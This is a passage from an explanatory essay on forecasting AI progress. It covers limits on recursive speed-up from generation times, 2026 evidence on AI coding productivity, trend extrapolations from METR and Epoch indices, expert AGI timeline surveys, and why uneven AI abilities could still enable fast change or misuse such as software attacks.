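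He proves that capability can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. In a 1985 example, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years, the speed has doubled infinitely many times. But if every increase takes at least, for example, a week, the speed stays finite at every date, however large each increase is.

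This result still allows growth so fast that the people living through it wouldn't care that it was finite. If every loop takes three months, and capability grows tenfold in the first, a hundredfold in the second, a thousandfold in the third and so on, then after two years it has grown by a factor of 10^36.

Ord's more practical claim for forecasts is that every important loop probably has a minimum length. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving the way companies train a model takes months. An AI can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

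Ord therefore thinks AI progress might speed up while automation shortens the loops, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can't get shorter, and finally level off. It could level off well below the limits of intelligence, for instance because AI has too little data on some subjects. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

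### From more code to more results

Evidence from 2026 suggests that much of the extra work AI does never becomes a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

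If programmers code 2.8 times as fast but release software only 1.3 times as fast, the formula for the 100-day project implies that coding took up about 36 per cent of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56 per cent. This estimate is crude, because some of the extra code may be worthless and AI may soon help with the rest of the work. Counting releases can also mislead, as the downloads show, since software that nobody uses changes very little.

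AI companies report large changes in their own work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, a figure based on ratings by its own models. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only about a third faster.

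Anthropic's test for a major acceleration is a sustained doubling of the pace of research, which is a more demanding measure than a count of code. A burst of progress while AI works through a backlog of easy ideas would not meet it, because the pace would soon fall again.

If overall AI progress had doubled in pace, the Epoch Capabilities Index would probably show it. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year, so there is no sign of a doubling yet. AI may still have contributed, since new ideas may have become harder to find and progress might have slowed without its help.

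### Forecasts that extend one index

The AI Futures Project relies heavily on METR's time horizon. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put its recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Here is what a simple extension of the trend gives, starting from the horizon of at least 16 hours that METR measured in March 2026:

| Time horizon needed | Date if it doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
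|---|---|---|
| A month of work (167 hours) | 2027 | 2028 |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | 2029 | 2032 |

These dates show why people who extend the index tend to expect transformative AI soon. Even if transformative AI requires AI to complete tasks ten times as long, it arrives only one to two years later. The dates aren't the AI Futures Project's own forecast, which also models how AI speeds up AI research.

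The dates are much more sensitive to the assumption that one horizon describes every kind of work. Suppose AI can do 16-hour software tasks but only one-hour tasks in planning laboratory experiments, where its horizon doubles every 18 months. It could then do tasks that take a year of work in software in 2028, but not in laboratory planning until 2042. The relevant date is 2028 if AI becomes transformative by writing software, but 2042 if it has to cure diseases.

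If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising by about 14 points a year, it would pass 200 in early 2029, but nobody knows whether AI with that score would be transformative. No score on the index corresponds to being able to run a company or design a drug. A forecaster has to assume what score such an achievement requires, and that assumption may fail if models improve at some tasks and not at others. If capability can't be measured on a single scale, the trend still predicts scores on similar benchmarks, but it doesn't give a date for transformative AI.

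### Forecasts about occupations

The Forecasting Research Institute asks people for forecasts instead of extrapolating from trends. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the typical expert gave an 80 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. To count as AGI, an AI must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

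Asking when AI will overtake professionals in every occupation doesn't require a scale of intelligence, since it compares AI with people one occupation at a time. But the answer depends on the occupation where AI takes longest to overtake professionals. Suppose there are 100 occupations, and the dates when AI overtakes professionals in them follow a bell curve with an average of 2034 and a standard deviation of four years. The first date would be around 2024 and the last around 2044, with half of the dates falling by 2034. Two forecasters who agree about all 100 dates could therefore give answers ten years apart if one is asked about half of the occupations and the other about all of them.

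So the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes partly from differences between the questions and partly from real disagreement about the pace of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Good benchmark results don't show that AI can do every job, but repeatedly underestimating progress is a reason to move the dates earlier.

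Forecasters can also ask about economic effects, such as when AI will double the rate at which regulators approve new drugs or raise a country's annual growth by five percentage points. These forecasts don't require choosing which occupations to consider or using a scale of intelligence, and anyone can check them against official records. They are weak as warnings, though, because the figures may change only after AI has become dangerous.

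### Fast change without a single scale

Giving up the single scale of intelligence removes one reason to expect transformative AI soon after human-level AI, but it isn't a reason to expect a long wait. An AI with uneven abilities can change a field once it is good enough at the tasks that matter there. In software and mathematics, a computer can check many results within seconds, so AI can practise and correct its mistakes quickly. AI research is largely digital too, although full-size experiments take longer. Slow progress at nursing or plumbing wouldn't delay AI in any of these fields.

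AI could also spread rapidly without becoming more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. If that continues, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A small business or a criminal could then afford work that only the largest companies can afford now. They add that the most advanced models may become more expensive to run, which matters most where people compete, as in defending computers against attack.

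An AI may need even fewer abilities to do harm than to do useful work. A finished product usually requires many tasks to go right, so the task done worst can delay the whole product. An attacker often needs only one of many possible methods to work. Suppose a company has 1,000 weaknesses in its software and a 99 per cent chance of repairing each one. The chance that it repairs them all is about 0.004 per cent. An AI that can find the remaining weaknesses is dangerous even if it can't learn a board game or run a laboratory. AI can already find many weaknesses in software, as its defensive use on Linux shows.

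Other kinds of harm have their own bottlenecks. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge, and each of these gives other people a chance to notice or stop her. Forecasters of risk therefore have to identify which abilities a particular harm requires and estimate when AI or the people using it will have all of them. For some computer attacks, that may be years before AI can do every office job, and for harms that require factories or armies, it may be afterwards.
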